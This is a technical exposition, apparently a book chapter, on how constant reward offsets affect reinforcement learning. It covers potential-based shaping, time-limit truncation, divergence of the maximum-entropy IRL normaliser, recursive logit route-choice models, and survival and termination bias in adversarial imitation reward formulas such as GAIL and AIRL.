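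Grześ gives an example of how shaping can go wrong when terminal states have nonzero potentials. An agent chooses between two terminal states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent's current state has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The first state therefore has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its original reward is lower.

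To turn an offset into a shaping reward, give every state before termination the same potential φ. An ordinary step then adds γφ − φ, which equals c if

φ = −c/(1 − γ).

The terminating step leads to a state with a potential of 0, so it adds

0 − φ = c/(1 − γ).

Receiving c at every step forever is worth c/(1 − γ). This is the sum of c for the terminating step and γc/(1 − γ) for an absorbing state that gives a reward of c at every later step. The theorem therefore allows an offset of c on ordinary steps, as long as the offset on the terminating step is c/(1 − γ).

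In the four-step example with c = −5 and γ = 0.99, ordinary steps lose 5 and the terminating step loses 500:

| Route | Original rewards | Discounted return | Shaped rewards | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −1, −1, −1, 5 | 1.88 | −6, −6, −6, −495 | −498.12 |
| Giving up | 0 | 0 | −500 | −500 |

The gap is 1.88 in both cases, and all the shaped rewards are below zero. The theorem is about optimal policies, but shaping also leaves the trajectory probabilities in control as inference unchanged, because it changes every return by the same −Φ(s_0) and so multiplies every weight by the same factor.

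A bare offset is what we get if we forget to set the terminal potential to zero. With a potential of φ everywhere, every step adds c, including the last, and the shaped return contains the leftover term γ^N φ. Together with −φ from the starting state, this comes to

−φ(1 − γ^N) = c(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ),

which is the discounted form of the offset from earlier. So the offset causes the same error as in Grześ's example, except that the potentials are equal and only the times of ending differ.

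Without discounting, a constant potential adds nothing to ordinary steps. No other potential can reproduce the offset if the agent can return to an earlier state, because the extra rewards around a loop must sum to zero, whereas an offset adds c for every step of the loop. There are no loops if the state includes the number of steps taken so far, t. The potential Φ = ct then adds c to every ordinary step, but the terminating step subtracts everything the earlier steps added.

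### When nobody chose the constant

The calculations so far assume that we know the offset, but if a program learns the rewards from people's judgements, the data may not determine it. In a common method, people compare pairs of short segments of behaviour, and the program looks for rewards that explain their choices. The program assumes that the probability of preferring the first segment is the logistic sigmoid of the first segment's total reward minus the second's.

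If both segments have the same number of steps, adding c to every reward adds the same amount to both totals. This leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so all values of c fit the data equally well. But if episodes can end early, the value of c that the program happens to learn may decide whether the agent finishes the task or avoids finishing it. Knox and colleagues found that, without a correction, the method performed catastrophically poorly on grids where episodes could end early, with both simulated and human preferences. They suggest that this weakness may partly explain why researchers so often force all episodes to have the same length.

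Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, address the problem by including transitions in the absorbing state, with their reward fixed at zero. Suppose one three-step segment terminates after its first step and spends the other two in the absorbing state, while another doesn't terminate early. Adding c to the reward for each step before the absorbing state now raises the first segment's total by c and the second's by 3c. People's choices between such segments therefore provide information about c.

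We can instead assume that people judge segments by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of optimal ones. On the grid where every move costs 1, any two moves have a total reward of −2, but two optimal moves have a regret of 0 and two wasted ones can have a regret of 4. A shift that changes which moves are optimal also changes the regrets, and therefore the predicted preferences. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret-based preferences identifies a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, including in variable-length tasks. This approach requires people to recognise good decisions, which is less plausible in fields they do not know well.

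### Time limits mistaken for endings

A program that treats truncation as termination sets the value of everything after the cut-off to zero. This is the same mistake as leaving the absorbing state unshifted, because in both cases the offset stops at the end of the recorded episode when it should continue.

Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat a time-limit cut-off as a true ending. If the agent should keep acting well after the time limit, the target for updating a value at a cut-off is r + γV(s′), as on any other step, rather than r alone. Yu and colleagues give the same rule for agents that cannot observe the time.

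Treating a time limit as termination can make an offset harmful even in a task that never ends. In such a task, an offset of c should add c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, or 100c at γ = 0.99. Suppose the program stops every episode after 200 steps, treats this as termination, and does not show the agent how much time is left. As Pardo and colleagues explain, the apparent chance of termination in a state then depends on the agent's behaviour. The episode seems to end in the starting state with probability 1/200 per step if the agent stays there throughout, but never if the agent always leaves at once.

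For the agent that stays, the offset's contribution to the learned value satisfies

V = c + 0.99 × (199/200) × V,

which gives V ≈ 67c instead of 100c. With a negative offset, the state looks better than it should because the costs seem to stop. With a positive offset it looks worse. All the episodes have the same length, but states differ in how often a cut-off follows them, so the offset distorts the comparison between them.

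Pardo and colleagues ran one test with a constant reward of −1 per step, though they did not vary the offset. An agent had to cross a grid, and episodes were cut off after 200 steps. The agent learned partly from a memory of earlier steps. When the program treated cut-offs as terminations, performance fell quickly as the memory grew. When it instead estimated the value of the state at each cut-off, the agent learned much faster and the size of the memory made almost no difference.

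In another of their grids, reaching one goal gave a reward of 50 and reaching the other gave 20, each move gave a reward of -1, and episodes stopped after three steps. The agent that treated cut-offs as terminations always headed for the closer goal. The agent with the correct targets learned to head for the more valuable one, which is the better policy without a time limit.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same correction on simulated walking robots. The gains were clearest for Ant and HalfCheetah, two robots that reach the time limit more readily than the others. These experiments show that the mistake matters in practice, but because the correction restores all the missing future reward at once, they don't show how much of the harm comes from the constant part of the reward.

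*rl-triton* (2026), a library that runs these calculations on graphics processors, requires the value after a truncation to be supplied separately, because the next value in its memory belongs to the first state of the next episode.

The distinction also affects shaping. Grześ requires a potential of zero wherever an episode stops, including at a cut-off after a fixed number of steps. This is correct if the program counts no reward after the cut-off. But if the program adds an estimate of the shaped value of the last state, that estimate contains −Φ(s_N), which, once discounted, cancels the γ^N Φ(s_N) left over from the shaping rewards. Setting the potential to zero would then leave −γ^N Φ(s_N) in the return, which is the error the rule is meant to prevent.

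## When the sum over all episode lengths is infinite, and how demonstrations fix the offset

Time limits cause errors when a program treats them as endings, but they keep the normaliser Z finite, because a problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many trajectories up to a given length. Without a limit, an agent that can return to earlier states has infinitely many trajectories, since it can loop any number of times before it finishes. The reward offset determines whether the exponentiated returns of these trajectories add up to infinity, in which case the trajectory probabilities do not exist.

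### The growth rate of the sum

Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. Let M be a square matrix with one row and one column for each non-terminal state. Its entry for states i and j is the sum of exp(r/τ) over the actions that lead from i to j, or zero if there are none. Let b be the vector of terminating weights, whose entry for state i is the sum of exp(r/τ) over the actions that end the episode from state i.

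Multiplying by M adds one more step and sums over all the ways to take it. The entry of M^k b for a given state is therefore the total weight of all trajectories that start there, take k steps without terminating, and then terminate. Adding these up for every k gives

Z = b + Mb + M²b + M³b + …,

where we read off the entry for the starting state.

This is a geometric series in the matrix M. For positive x, the ordinary series 1 + x + x² + … has a finite sum only if x is below 1. The quantity corresponding to x here is the spectral radius ρ(M), the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of M. In the long run, each extra step multiplies the total weight by about ρ(M). If we leave out states that the agent cannot reach or cannot finish from, Z is finite exactly when ρ(M) is below 1.

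*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which describes the 360-million-parameter route model mentioned earlier, proves a version of this condition and explains it by comparing how the number of paths and their weights change with length. There are more paths at greater lengths, but when steps have negative rewards, longer paths have lower weights on average. The sum is finite only if the weights fall faster than the number of paths grows.

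An offset c multiplies every entry of M by exp(c/τ), so it multiplies the spectral radius by the same factor. Z is therefore finite only if

c < −τ log ρ(M).

The right-hand side is the critical offset. As c approaches it from below, the expected length of an episode grows without limit.

### Two loops and an exit

A simple example has one state and three actions, each with reward r, and τ = 1. Two actions loop back to the state and the third ends the episode. There are 2^n ways to loop n times and then leave, each with a return of (n + 1)r. M is the single number 2exp(r), so the sum over all episode lengths converges only if r is below −log 2, or about −0.693.

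Each extra loop multiplies the total weight by x = 2exp(r), so the mean number of loops is x/(1 − x). The second column of the table gives this mean, and the third gives the mean recalculated with a uniform prior of 1/3 for each action.

| Reward of every action | Mean loops, no prior | Mean loops, prior of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| −0.7 | 145 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | undefined | 0.7 |
| 0 | undefined | 2 |
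| 0.4 | undefined | 182 |
| 0.5 | undefined | undefined |

Negative rewards are therefore not enough to keep the sum finite. At r = −0.5, each extra loop doubles the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each by 0.61, so the total keeps growing. An agent that maximised its return would still leave at once, because each loop lowers the return.

The prior raises the limit from −0.693 to +0.405. It acts as an offset of −log 3, so rewards can be 1.099 higher before the sum diverges. If no reward exceeds zero, the normaliser with the prior is the probability that every step is optimal, so it is finite. Keeping rewards at or below zero therefore guarantees a finite normaliser if soft values average over actions, as in the proof for fixed-length episodes, but not if they sum over actions.

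The condition also depends on temperature, and with no prior it becomes r < −τ log 2. A reward of −1 satisfies this at τ = 1 but not at τ = 2, where the limit is −1.39. As τ approaches zero, the only requirement is that no loop has a positive total reward. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2020) gives the equivalent rule for shortest paths, that the problem makes sense only if no cycle has a negative cost.

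### Problems that end at the first exit

Control theorists reached the same equations from a different starting point. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, starts from a process that runs by itself, with no controller. The controller can change the transition probabilities, but pays for doing so according to how far they depart from the uncontrolled ones. In the version that ends when the process first reaches a terminal state, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, define the exponentiated value of each earlier state as

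z(s) = exp(−cost(s)) × the average of z(s′) under the uncontrolled process.

This is the version with a prior, because the uncontrolled probabilities add up to one. If no cost is negative and the uncontrolled process can always reach an end, the solution is finite.

They also show how to convert a problem that sums over actions into this form. The new cost of a state is −log Σ exp(−cost), where the sum runs over its actions. In the two-loop example at r = −0.5, each action costs 0.5, so the converted cost is 0.5 − log 3 = −0.60. This negative cost is a reward of 0.60 for every step the agent spends in the state, which makes it less surprising that the sum over episode lengths diverges.

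Their treatment of processes that never end explains what the critical offset means. When the aim is to minimise average cost per step, the equation becomes an eigenvalue problem with eigenvalue exp(−c̄), where c̄ is the lowest average cost. Applied to M, this means that τ log ρ(M) is the highest average reward per step, including the entropy bonus, that an agent can earn if it never finishes. In the example it is r + log 2, or +0.19 at r = −0.5. A finished episode earns zero per step, so Z is finite only if this average is below zero. Otherwise Z is infinite, which is the extreme case of survival bias.

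In Dvijotham and Todorov's shortest-path example, every step has the same cost, so the reward is just a constant offset. The uncontrolled process picks each neighbouring node with equal probability. As the cost grows, the solution approaches the ordinary shortest path. In the two-loop example, the mean number of loops falls from 2 at zero cost to 0.3 at a cost of 1 and 0.005 at a cost of 5.

### What discounting does and does not fix

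Ziebart and colleagues warn that the normaliser can diverge in problems with zero-reward absorbing states, even when all rewards are negative. They add that it always converges if the number of steps is limited or the rewards are discounted. But whether discounting helps depends on where the discount is applied.

Discounting the returns does not make the sum finite. With γ = 0.99 and r = −1 at every step, each discounted return is at least −100, so each trajectory has a weight of at least exp(−100). There are infinitely many trajectories, so their weights add up to infinity.

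We can instead treat the discount as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends after each step. Conditioning exactly on optimality then multiplies M by γ, which is the same as an offset of τ log γ. At γ = 0.99 and τ = 1 this offset is only −0.01, so the limit in the two-loop example moves from −0.693 to −0.683.

The usual method puts the discount γ inside the soft Bellman equation, as Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′). This also discounts the entropy bonus of later actions, and Gleave and Toyer say that this discounting is necessary for convergence when there is no last step. If rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions, the equation has exactly one finite solution for any γ below 1. But V is no longer the logarithm of a sum over trajectories. Exponentiating the equation raises exp(V) to the power γ, so the result is no longer linear. Dvijotham and Todorov leave discounted problems out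 of their framework for that reason.

Finite soft values do not make the offset harmless. In the two-loop example with γ = 0.99 and no prior:

| Reward of every action | Soft value | Chance of leaving at each step | Mean loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 2.8 |
| −0.5 | 19.3 | 1 in 400 million | 400 million |

Adding 0.5 to every reward leaves an agent that almost never finishes. Without discounting, the calculation would have failed and somebody would have noticed.

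### Failures in route-choice models

Transport researchers encounter the spectral condition in the recursive logit model, which describes a traveller who uses the soft policy exp((Q − V)/τ) to pick the next stretch of road at each junction. Zimmermann and Frejinger formulate this as an undiscounted problem with a zero-reward absorbing destination, and link it to the inverse reinforcement learning of Ziebart and colleagues. Real road networks contain loops, so the model includes routes that circle a block any number of times.

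To fit the model, a program tries some weights for features such as distance, computes the soft values, compares the predictions with recorded routes, adjusts the weights and repeats. If ρ(M) reaches 1 for any weights it tries, the soft values don't exist and the fit fails, even if they do exist at the best weights. *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (Oyama, 2022) reports that researchers often try to avoid this by including only features that lower the reward and adding a large fixed penalty for U-turns, but neither measure guarantees success.

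*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion and Its Application to Transportation* (2020) subtracts a penalty proportional to log |A| at a junction with |A| onward roads. The penalty is meant to represent travellers who dislike having many options, but it also helps keep the sum finite. With τ = 1 and a coefficient of 1, it is the same as a uniform action prior. In the two-loop example, a coefficient of κ moves the limit on r to −0.693 + 1.099κ.

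The Google Maps team saw large jumps in the training loss, mostly when rewards came close to zero. These jumps are expected, since the loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded routes and so contains log Z. The team kept all rewards at or below zero and carefully chose the starting weights, learning rates and stopping rules. The backward calculation also slows down near the limit. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by about ρ(M), so in the two-loop example, halving the error takes about two sweeps at r = −1 and about 100 at r = −0.7.

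Another of their methods avoids the problem by using soft values for a limited number of steps and assuming that the traveller takes the best route after that. With a limit of ten steps, it trained 70% faster than the unlimited version and predicted routes slightly better.

Oyama avoids an infinite sum by limiting the length of the whole trip. The prism model gives each traveller a maximum number of steps T, and allows a move only if the traveller can still reach the destination in the remaining steps. The sum then has finitely many terms, so it is finite for any weights. Soft values depend on both the location and the number of steps already taken, and travellers who have used most of their steps head more directly for the destination.

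Oyama first tested this on simulated trips through a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, with ten samples of 2,400 trips each. The reward of a road depended on its length and capacity. When both weights were negative, the standard model and the prism model gave the same estimates to four decimal places. When capacity had a positive weight, the standard model failed on all ten samples, even though the true weights satisfied the spectral condition. The prism model succeeded on all ten, with average estimates of −2.48 for length and 1.98 for capacity, against true values of −2.5 and 2.0.

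In these failures, the optimiser left the region where Z is finite, even though its starting point and the true weights were both inside. The Google Maps paper proves that this region is convex when rewards are linear in the weights, so the straight line between these two points stays inside it. The optimiser left the region because it took too large a step in another direction. From a different starting point, the standard model converged to the true weights.

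The second test used GPS records of 410 walks around Kannai Station in Yokohama, on a network of 2,398 links. Oyama expected pedestrians to dislike distance and crossings but to like greenery. Both models worked until greenery was included, when the standard model failed from all 41 starting points. The prism model estimated weights of −0.266 per ten metres and +0.049 per ten metres with greenery, so walking along a green street felt about 18% shorter. The standard model also converged when Oyama started it from these estimates, giving −0.318 and +0.054, which shows that the search had again failed to find a valid solution that existed.

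The prism model also better predicted walks held out from the fit. Its average log-probability per held-out walk was −3.705, against −3.977 for the standard model, so it gave a typical held-out walk about 31% more probability. But the limits on length came from all 410 walks, including the held-out ones, which may have given it an advantage.

The limit also affects the estimates. Oyama set it by multiplying the fewest possible steps by a detour ratio, and raised it where a recorded walk was longer. Raising the ratio from 1.25 to 2 changed the weight on distance from −0.265 to −0.284, closer to the standard model's −0.318. A tight limit already rules out long detours, so a weaker distance penalty can fit the recorded walks. Tight limits can also exclude routes that people take. When Oyama set the limits without using the held-out walks, the strictest setting excluded 22% of those walks on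 average.

### How episode lengths reveal the offset

If the offset changes how long episodes last, the lengths of recorded episodes should tell us something about the offset. Suppose a demonstration ζ has T steps. With an offset c, its log-probability is

log p(ζ) = log dyn(ζ) + (R(ζ) + cT)/τ − log Z(c).

Raising c slightly increases the second term at a rate of T/τ. It also increases the weight of every trajectory in Z, at a rate proportional to that trajectory's length, so log Z rises at a rate of E[T]/τ, where E[T] is the expected length under the model. The derivative is therefore

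d log p(ζ)/dc = (T − E[T])/τ.

If the average demonstration is longer than the average episode under the model, the best-fitting c is higher than the current one, and if it is shorter, the best-fitting c is lower. At the best fit, the two averages are equal. This is a special case of a rule in Ziebart and colleagues, where the gradient for any feature's weight is the feature's demonstrated count minus its expected count. The rule applies because the offset c is the weight of a feature that counts 1 at every step.

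The second derivative is minus the variance of T divided by τ², which is negative whenever the model allows trajectories of different lengths, so there is at most one best offset. As c falls, the expected length approaches the shortest possible length, and as c rises towards the critical offset, the expected length grows without limit. So for any average demonstrated length above the shortest possible one, exactly one offset fits best, and it lies below the critical offset. Ziebart and colleagues make the same point about reward weights in general, saying that the best weights give a finite normaliser if all the demonstrations end after finitely many steps.

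In the two-loop example with no prior, a mean of m loops gives

r = log(m/(m + 1)) − log 2.

A mean of m = 4 gives r = −0.92, and a mean of 100 gives r = −0.70. However long the demonstrations are, r stays below −0.693. If all demonstrators leave immediately, m is zero and the estimate diverges to minus infinity. Every trajectory contains exactly one exit, so the reward for leaving does not affect these probabilities, and the lengths determine only the reward for looping.

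We can also use the variance to calculate how precise the estimate is. At r = −1, the number of loops has a standard deviation of 3.2, so with 100 demonstrations the standard error of r is about 0.03.

With a uniform prior, the same data give an estimated offset log 3 higher. A mean of 4 loops then gives +0.18 instead of −0.92, although both fits predict identical behaviour. We therefore need to know how the model counts actions before we can tell from the sign of a fitted offset whether people like or dislike each extra step.

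If every possible trajectory has the same length, then E[T] = T whatever c is, so the derivative is always zero and no amount of data can identify the offset. Demonstrations of equal length can still identify it if the model allows other lengths. If every demonstration in the two-loop example loops exactly three times, the estimated offset is −0.98.

Gleave and Toyer match discounted feature counts, and the discounting makes long episodes less informative. At γ = 0.99, an episode of 500 steps counts as 99.3 steps and one of 1,000 counts as almost 100, so the fit barely distinguishes between them.

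### Selected and unfinished demonstrations

The derivative depends on how the demonstrations differ from all the episodes possible under the model, so any rule that selects episodes by length can bias the offset. The taxi study fitted such an offset, a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment. Ziebart and colleagues first discarded about 30% of the trips because they were too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They also compared each remaining trip only with a limited set of reasonably good routes, so the 1.4 seconds is specific to that set. The Google Maps team likewise removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long.

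Recordings that stop too early cause a similar bias. Suppose people behave according to the two-loop example with r = −0.92 and no prior, so that they loop four times on average, but the recording always stops after five loops. About a third of the recordings then contain no exit. With plenty of data, the estimate depends on how we treat them:

| Treatment of unfinished recordings | Mean loops in the data | Estimated r |
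|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 1.56 | −1.19 |
| Treat the cut-off as an exit | 2.69 | −1.01 |
| Treat them as unfinished | 2.69 | −0.92 |

Only the last treatment recovers the right value. It gives an unfinished recording of H steps, from s_1 to s_H, where s_H is the state at the cut-off, the probability

dyn(ζ) · exp((R(ζ) + cH + V(s_H) − V(s_1))/τ).

The term V(s_H) accounts for every way the episode could have continued from s_H, as it does after a truncation. In the derivative, the length T becomes H plus the expected number of remaining steps. If no recording contains an exit, the fit keeps improving as the offset rises to its critical value, and the data give no finite estimate of how long people would have continued.

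*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) handles demonstrations of different lengths by summing only over trajectories no longer than the longest demonstration. It pads shorter demonstrations with an extra absorbing state whose reward is zero. This leaves the normaliser unchanged and makes computing time grow linearly with the maximum length instead of quadratically. To allow for an outside process that can stop an episode at any point, the model lets a trajectory move to the absorbing state from any state without penalty. The fitted offset therefore reflects when recordings stop as well as what the demonstrators wanted.

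The cap guarantees a finite sum, but the fitted offset is then no longer guaranteed to lie below the critical value. Suppose three people in the two-loop example loop 0, 5 and 5 times. Without a cap, the estimated offset is −0.96. If the sum stops at five loops, the estimate is −0.39, which is above the critical value of −0.693, so the sum becomes infinite once the cap is removed.

### Comparisons between segments

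When people compare two segments of behaviour instead of demonstrating the task, the offset affects their predicted choice only through the difference in length. If the segments have n_1 and n_2 steps before termination, and the model gives a probability P to the choice of the first, then choosing it changes the log-likelihood at a rate of

(n_1 − n_2)(1 − P)

as c increases. Equal-length segments therefore help to identify the offset only if they can include absorbing steps, as in the work of Knox and colleagues, and one terminates before the other. Such pairs may be rare. If one segment in 100 contains an early termination, only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs say anything about the offset.

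Fitting a reward to comparisons also doesn't keep c below the critical value, whereas fitting it to complete demonstrations does. The probability of a choice depends only on the two segments being compared, so it is finite for any offset. In the two-loop example, a program could learn a reward of −0.5 for every action and predict people's choices perfectly, even though no undiscounted soft policy exists for that reward.

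## The sign of rewards computed from a discriminator

When a program fits a reward to complete demonstrations, the lengths of the demonstrations determine the offset. Adversarial imitation learning instead trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, then uses a fixed formula to turn the classifier's output into a reward. Some formulas give only positive rewards and others only negative ones, so the choice of formula can determine whether the learner prolongs an episode or ends it early.

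### How adversarial imitation works

The idea comes from programs that generate images. In *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), one neural network produces samples while a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real data. The first network learns to fool the second. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied this to behaviour. Their algorithm, GAIL for short, needs recordings of an expert, which may be a person or a trained program. It then repeats three steps:

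1. The learner acts with its current policy, and the program records each state and the action taken there.
2. The program trains the discriminator D to separate these state-action pairs from the expert's. D(s, a) is the probability that a pair came from the expert.
3. A formula turns D(s, a) into a reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more of it.

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe current methods with the same three steps. The rewards change in every round, because the discriminator keeps learning too. If the learner ends up behaving exactly like the expert, the discriminator can only guess, and D is 0.5 for everything they do. (Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that a pair came from the learner, so their formulas look different from the ones below.)

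The visit frequency ρ(s, a) is the share of an agent's steps on which it is in state s and takes action a. Write ρ_E for the expert's frequency and ρ_π for the learner's. If the discriminator sees equally many pairs from each and learns perfectly, it gives

D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π).

For example, if a pair makes up 6% of the expert's steps and 2% of the learner's, D is 0.75. The logit, log D − log(1 − D), is then log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, the log of the ratio between the two frequencies. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) uses this identity to compare the reward formulas.

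### Four reward formulas

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive because Ho and Ermon's derivation allows only negative costs, and a negative cost is a positive reward. The reward log D is never positive, and Kostrikov and colleagues describe it as a frequent choice for tasks with a penalty at every step. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the discriminator's logit as the reward in their algorithm, AIRL. Ghasemipour and colleagues multiply the logit by its exponential and reverse the sign to get the reward for FAIRL.

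| Reward | Range | At D = 0.1 | At D = 0.5 | At D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) (GAIL) | 0 to ∞ | 0.105 | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| log D | −∞ to 0 | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.105 |
| logit (AIRL) | −∞ to ∞ | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |
| −logit · exp(logit) (FAIRL) | −∞ to 0.368 | 0.244 | 0 | −19.8 |

The first three rewards rise with D, so they always rank two single steps in the same order. But they can differ in sign, which affects whether another step is worth taking. At D = 0.5, a further step adds 0.693 under GAIL, subtracts 0.693 under log D, and makes no difference under AIRL.

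The logit is the sum of the other two rewards, log D and −log(1 − D). It is close to log D when D is near 0 and close to GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), when D is near 1, because the other term is then almost zero.

FAIRL's reward peaks where D is about 0.27, when the expert visits a state-action pair about 37% as often as the learner does. The reward falls steeply once the expert visits the pair more often than the learner. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as making the learner cover the expert's rare behaviour before its common behaviour.

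### The formula that satisfies the bound

Control as inference reads exp(reward) as the probability that a step was optimal. At τ = 1, the four formulas give:

| Reward | exp(reward) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1/(1 − D) | at least 1 |
| log D | D | 0 to 1 |
| logit | D/(1 − D) = ρ_E/ρ_π | any positive number |
| −logit · exp(logit) | u^(−u), where u = ρ_E/ρ_π | 0 to 1.44 |

Only log D always gives a valid probability, and with it a step is "optimal" with the probability that it came from the expert. But log D also produces termination bias. In the rejection sampler from earlier, a step survives with probability D, so a ten-step route with D = 0.5 throughout survives once in 1,024 attempts on average. A one-step exit survives more often unless its D is below 1/1,024.

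An expert who occasionally fails can therefore teach the learner to fail. Suppose the expert quits by accident on the first step of 1 episode in 100, and otherwise takes ten steps to finish. If the learner copies this behaviour perfectly, D = 0.5 for both quitting and continuing. Quitting then gives a return of −0.69 and finishing gives −6.93, so the learner can raise its return by quitting more often than the expert does.

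The bias comes from requiring every step to be optimal. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) replaces "optimal" with an event the user wants, and uses a discriminator to learn the event's probability from examples. If this probability is exp(reward), the usual bound applies. It also gives an objective that favours behaviour likely to make the event happen at least once, rather than at every step. If the event has a probability of 0.5 at each of two steps, it happens at both with probability 0.25 and at least once with probability 0.75. Adding a step can lower the probability that the event happens every time, but it cannot lower the probability that it happens at least once.

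GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), has no upper limit, so subtracting a constant cannot make it nonpositive everywhere. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) points out that, in practice, programs cap the reward by keeping 1 − D at or above a small number ε. With ε = 0.01, the largest reward is 4.61. Subtracting 4.61 makes every reward nonpositive, but a step with D = 0.5 then earns −3.91 instead of +0.69. This replaces the survival bias with a termination bias more than five times as strong as that of log D, which gives −0.69 for the same step.

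Sometimes this is the purpose of the shift. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes an imitation method whose rewards come from the likelihood of actions under a fitted policy, not from a discriminator. In robot tasks that end with success, positive rewards encourage the robot never to finish, so the method subtracts the largest possible reward from each one. This is reasonable if success is the only way to end an episode. If dropping an object also ends the episode, the same shift encourages the robot to drop it.

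AIRL contains a second quantity that satisfies the bound. Fu, Luo and Levine build their discriminator as

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where f is a learned function and π is the learner's policy. The logit is then f − log π(a | s). They prove that at the optimum exp(f) equals the expert's probability of choosing the action, which cannot exceed one if there are finitely many actions. On its own, f would penalise almost every step, but −log π acts as an entropy bonus and cancels the penalty once the learner matches the expert. If both choose evenly between two actions, f is −0.69 and the bonus is +0.69.

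### A loop that pays more than the goal

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with three states, s_1, s_2 and the goal s_g. From s_1 the agent can only move to s_2. From s_2 it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to s_1. The expert reaches the goal in two steps. A learner takes four steps, going to s_2, back to s_1, to s_2 again and then to the goal.

Moving from s_1 to s_2 makes up half of each agent's steps, so D is 0.5. Moving to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3. The expert never moves back, so D is 0 there. GAIL's rewards are therefore:

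| Move | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| s_1 to s_2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| s_2 to s_g | 2/3 | 1.099 |
| s_2 to s_1 | 0 | 0 |

(Kostrikov and colleagues give 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. The base scales all the rewards equally and does not affect the comparison.)

The discounted returns are

expert: 0.693 + 1.099γ

learner: 0.693 + 0 + 0.693γ² + 1.099γ³.

At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the loop has a return of 2.44, so the loop scores higher than the route the learner is supposed to copy. The expert's route scores higher only if γ is below about 0.73, and most applications use a discount much closer to 1. Under log D or the logit, moving back has a reward of minus infinity, so the loop scores lower than the expert's route.

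Further training raises the reward for the final move, but not by enough to correct this. As the learner reaches the goal less often, D for that move rises, and so does its reward. Suppose the learner chooses the goal on a fraction q of its visits to s_2. For the final move, D is then 1/(1 + q), which gives a reward of log((1 + q)/q). Going round the loop forever is worth 0.693γ/(1 − γ²) from s_2. The learner has no reason to change q when these two amounts are equal. At γ = 0.8 this happens at q = 0.27, but at γ = 0.99 the loop is worth 34.5 and q is about 1 in 10^15, so the learner settles on a policy that almost never finishes.

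Exact imitation means q = 1, where the final move has a reward of 0.693. This is stable only if

γ/(1 − γ²) ≤ 1,

so γ must be at most 0.618.

Jena and colleagues find the same number with a simpler argument. They imagine an oracle discriminator that gives a reward of R > 0 whenever the agent takes the expert's action and 0 otherwise. The expert finishes in p steps. Another agent copies the first p − 1 steps, then alternates between a wrong action and a right one and never finishes. Both earn the same until the last step. The expert then earns R once, while the other agent earns R on every second step, starting one step later. Measured from the expert's last step, looping is worth

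γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²),

which is at least R when γ ≥ 0.618. The length of the route has cancelled, so the problem is as bad for a short task as for a long one.

The oracle is never retrained, and it rewards every expert action equally. The three-state calculation includes retraining but reaches the same threshold, because D = 0.5 for all the expert's actions, which also gives them equal rewards. Both calculations assume that one wrong action undoes one step. If a loop took longer or included fewer of the expert's actions, it would be less rewarding, and the threshold would be higher.

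### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena and colleagues propose the logit as a neutral reward that avoids both biases. Their oracle now gives +R for the expert's action and −R for any other. An agent that loops by alternating wrong and right actions earns −R, then +R, repeatedly. With discounting, each loss outweighs the gain that follows it, so looping has a negative return, while finishing earns +R. An agent that ends the episode early must take a wrong action to do so, which earns −R where the expert earns +R. The expert's route therefore beats both alternatives for every discount factor.

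This argument depends on how far back a wrong action takes the agent. Suppose the expert needs five steps, and a wrong action in the last state before the goal returns the agent to the start. Each lap earns four rewards of +R and one of −R, for a total of 3R. At γ = 0.99, repeating the lap forever is worth about 61R, compared with 4.9R for finishing. So even with the oracle, a symmetric reward can lead to survival bias.

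A discriminator that retrains does better than the oracle in this case. Each of the four correct moves makes up a fifth of the looping agent's steps and a fifth of the expert's, so its logit is 0. The logit is minus infinity for the jump back, which the expert never makes, and plus infinity for the final move, which the agent never makes. The next policy update therefore favours finishing.

The strongest theoretical reason to use the logit is that at the end of training, when the learner matches the expert, it is 0 for everything they do. Entering an absorbing state with an implicit reward of 0 is then worth the same as taking another step. The expert who quits in 1 episode in 100 causes no trouble with this reward, because quitting and finishing both have a return of 0.

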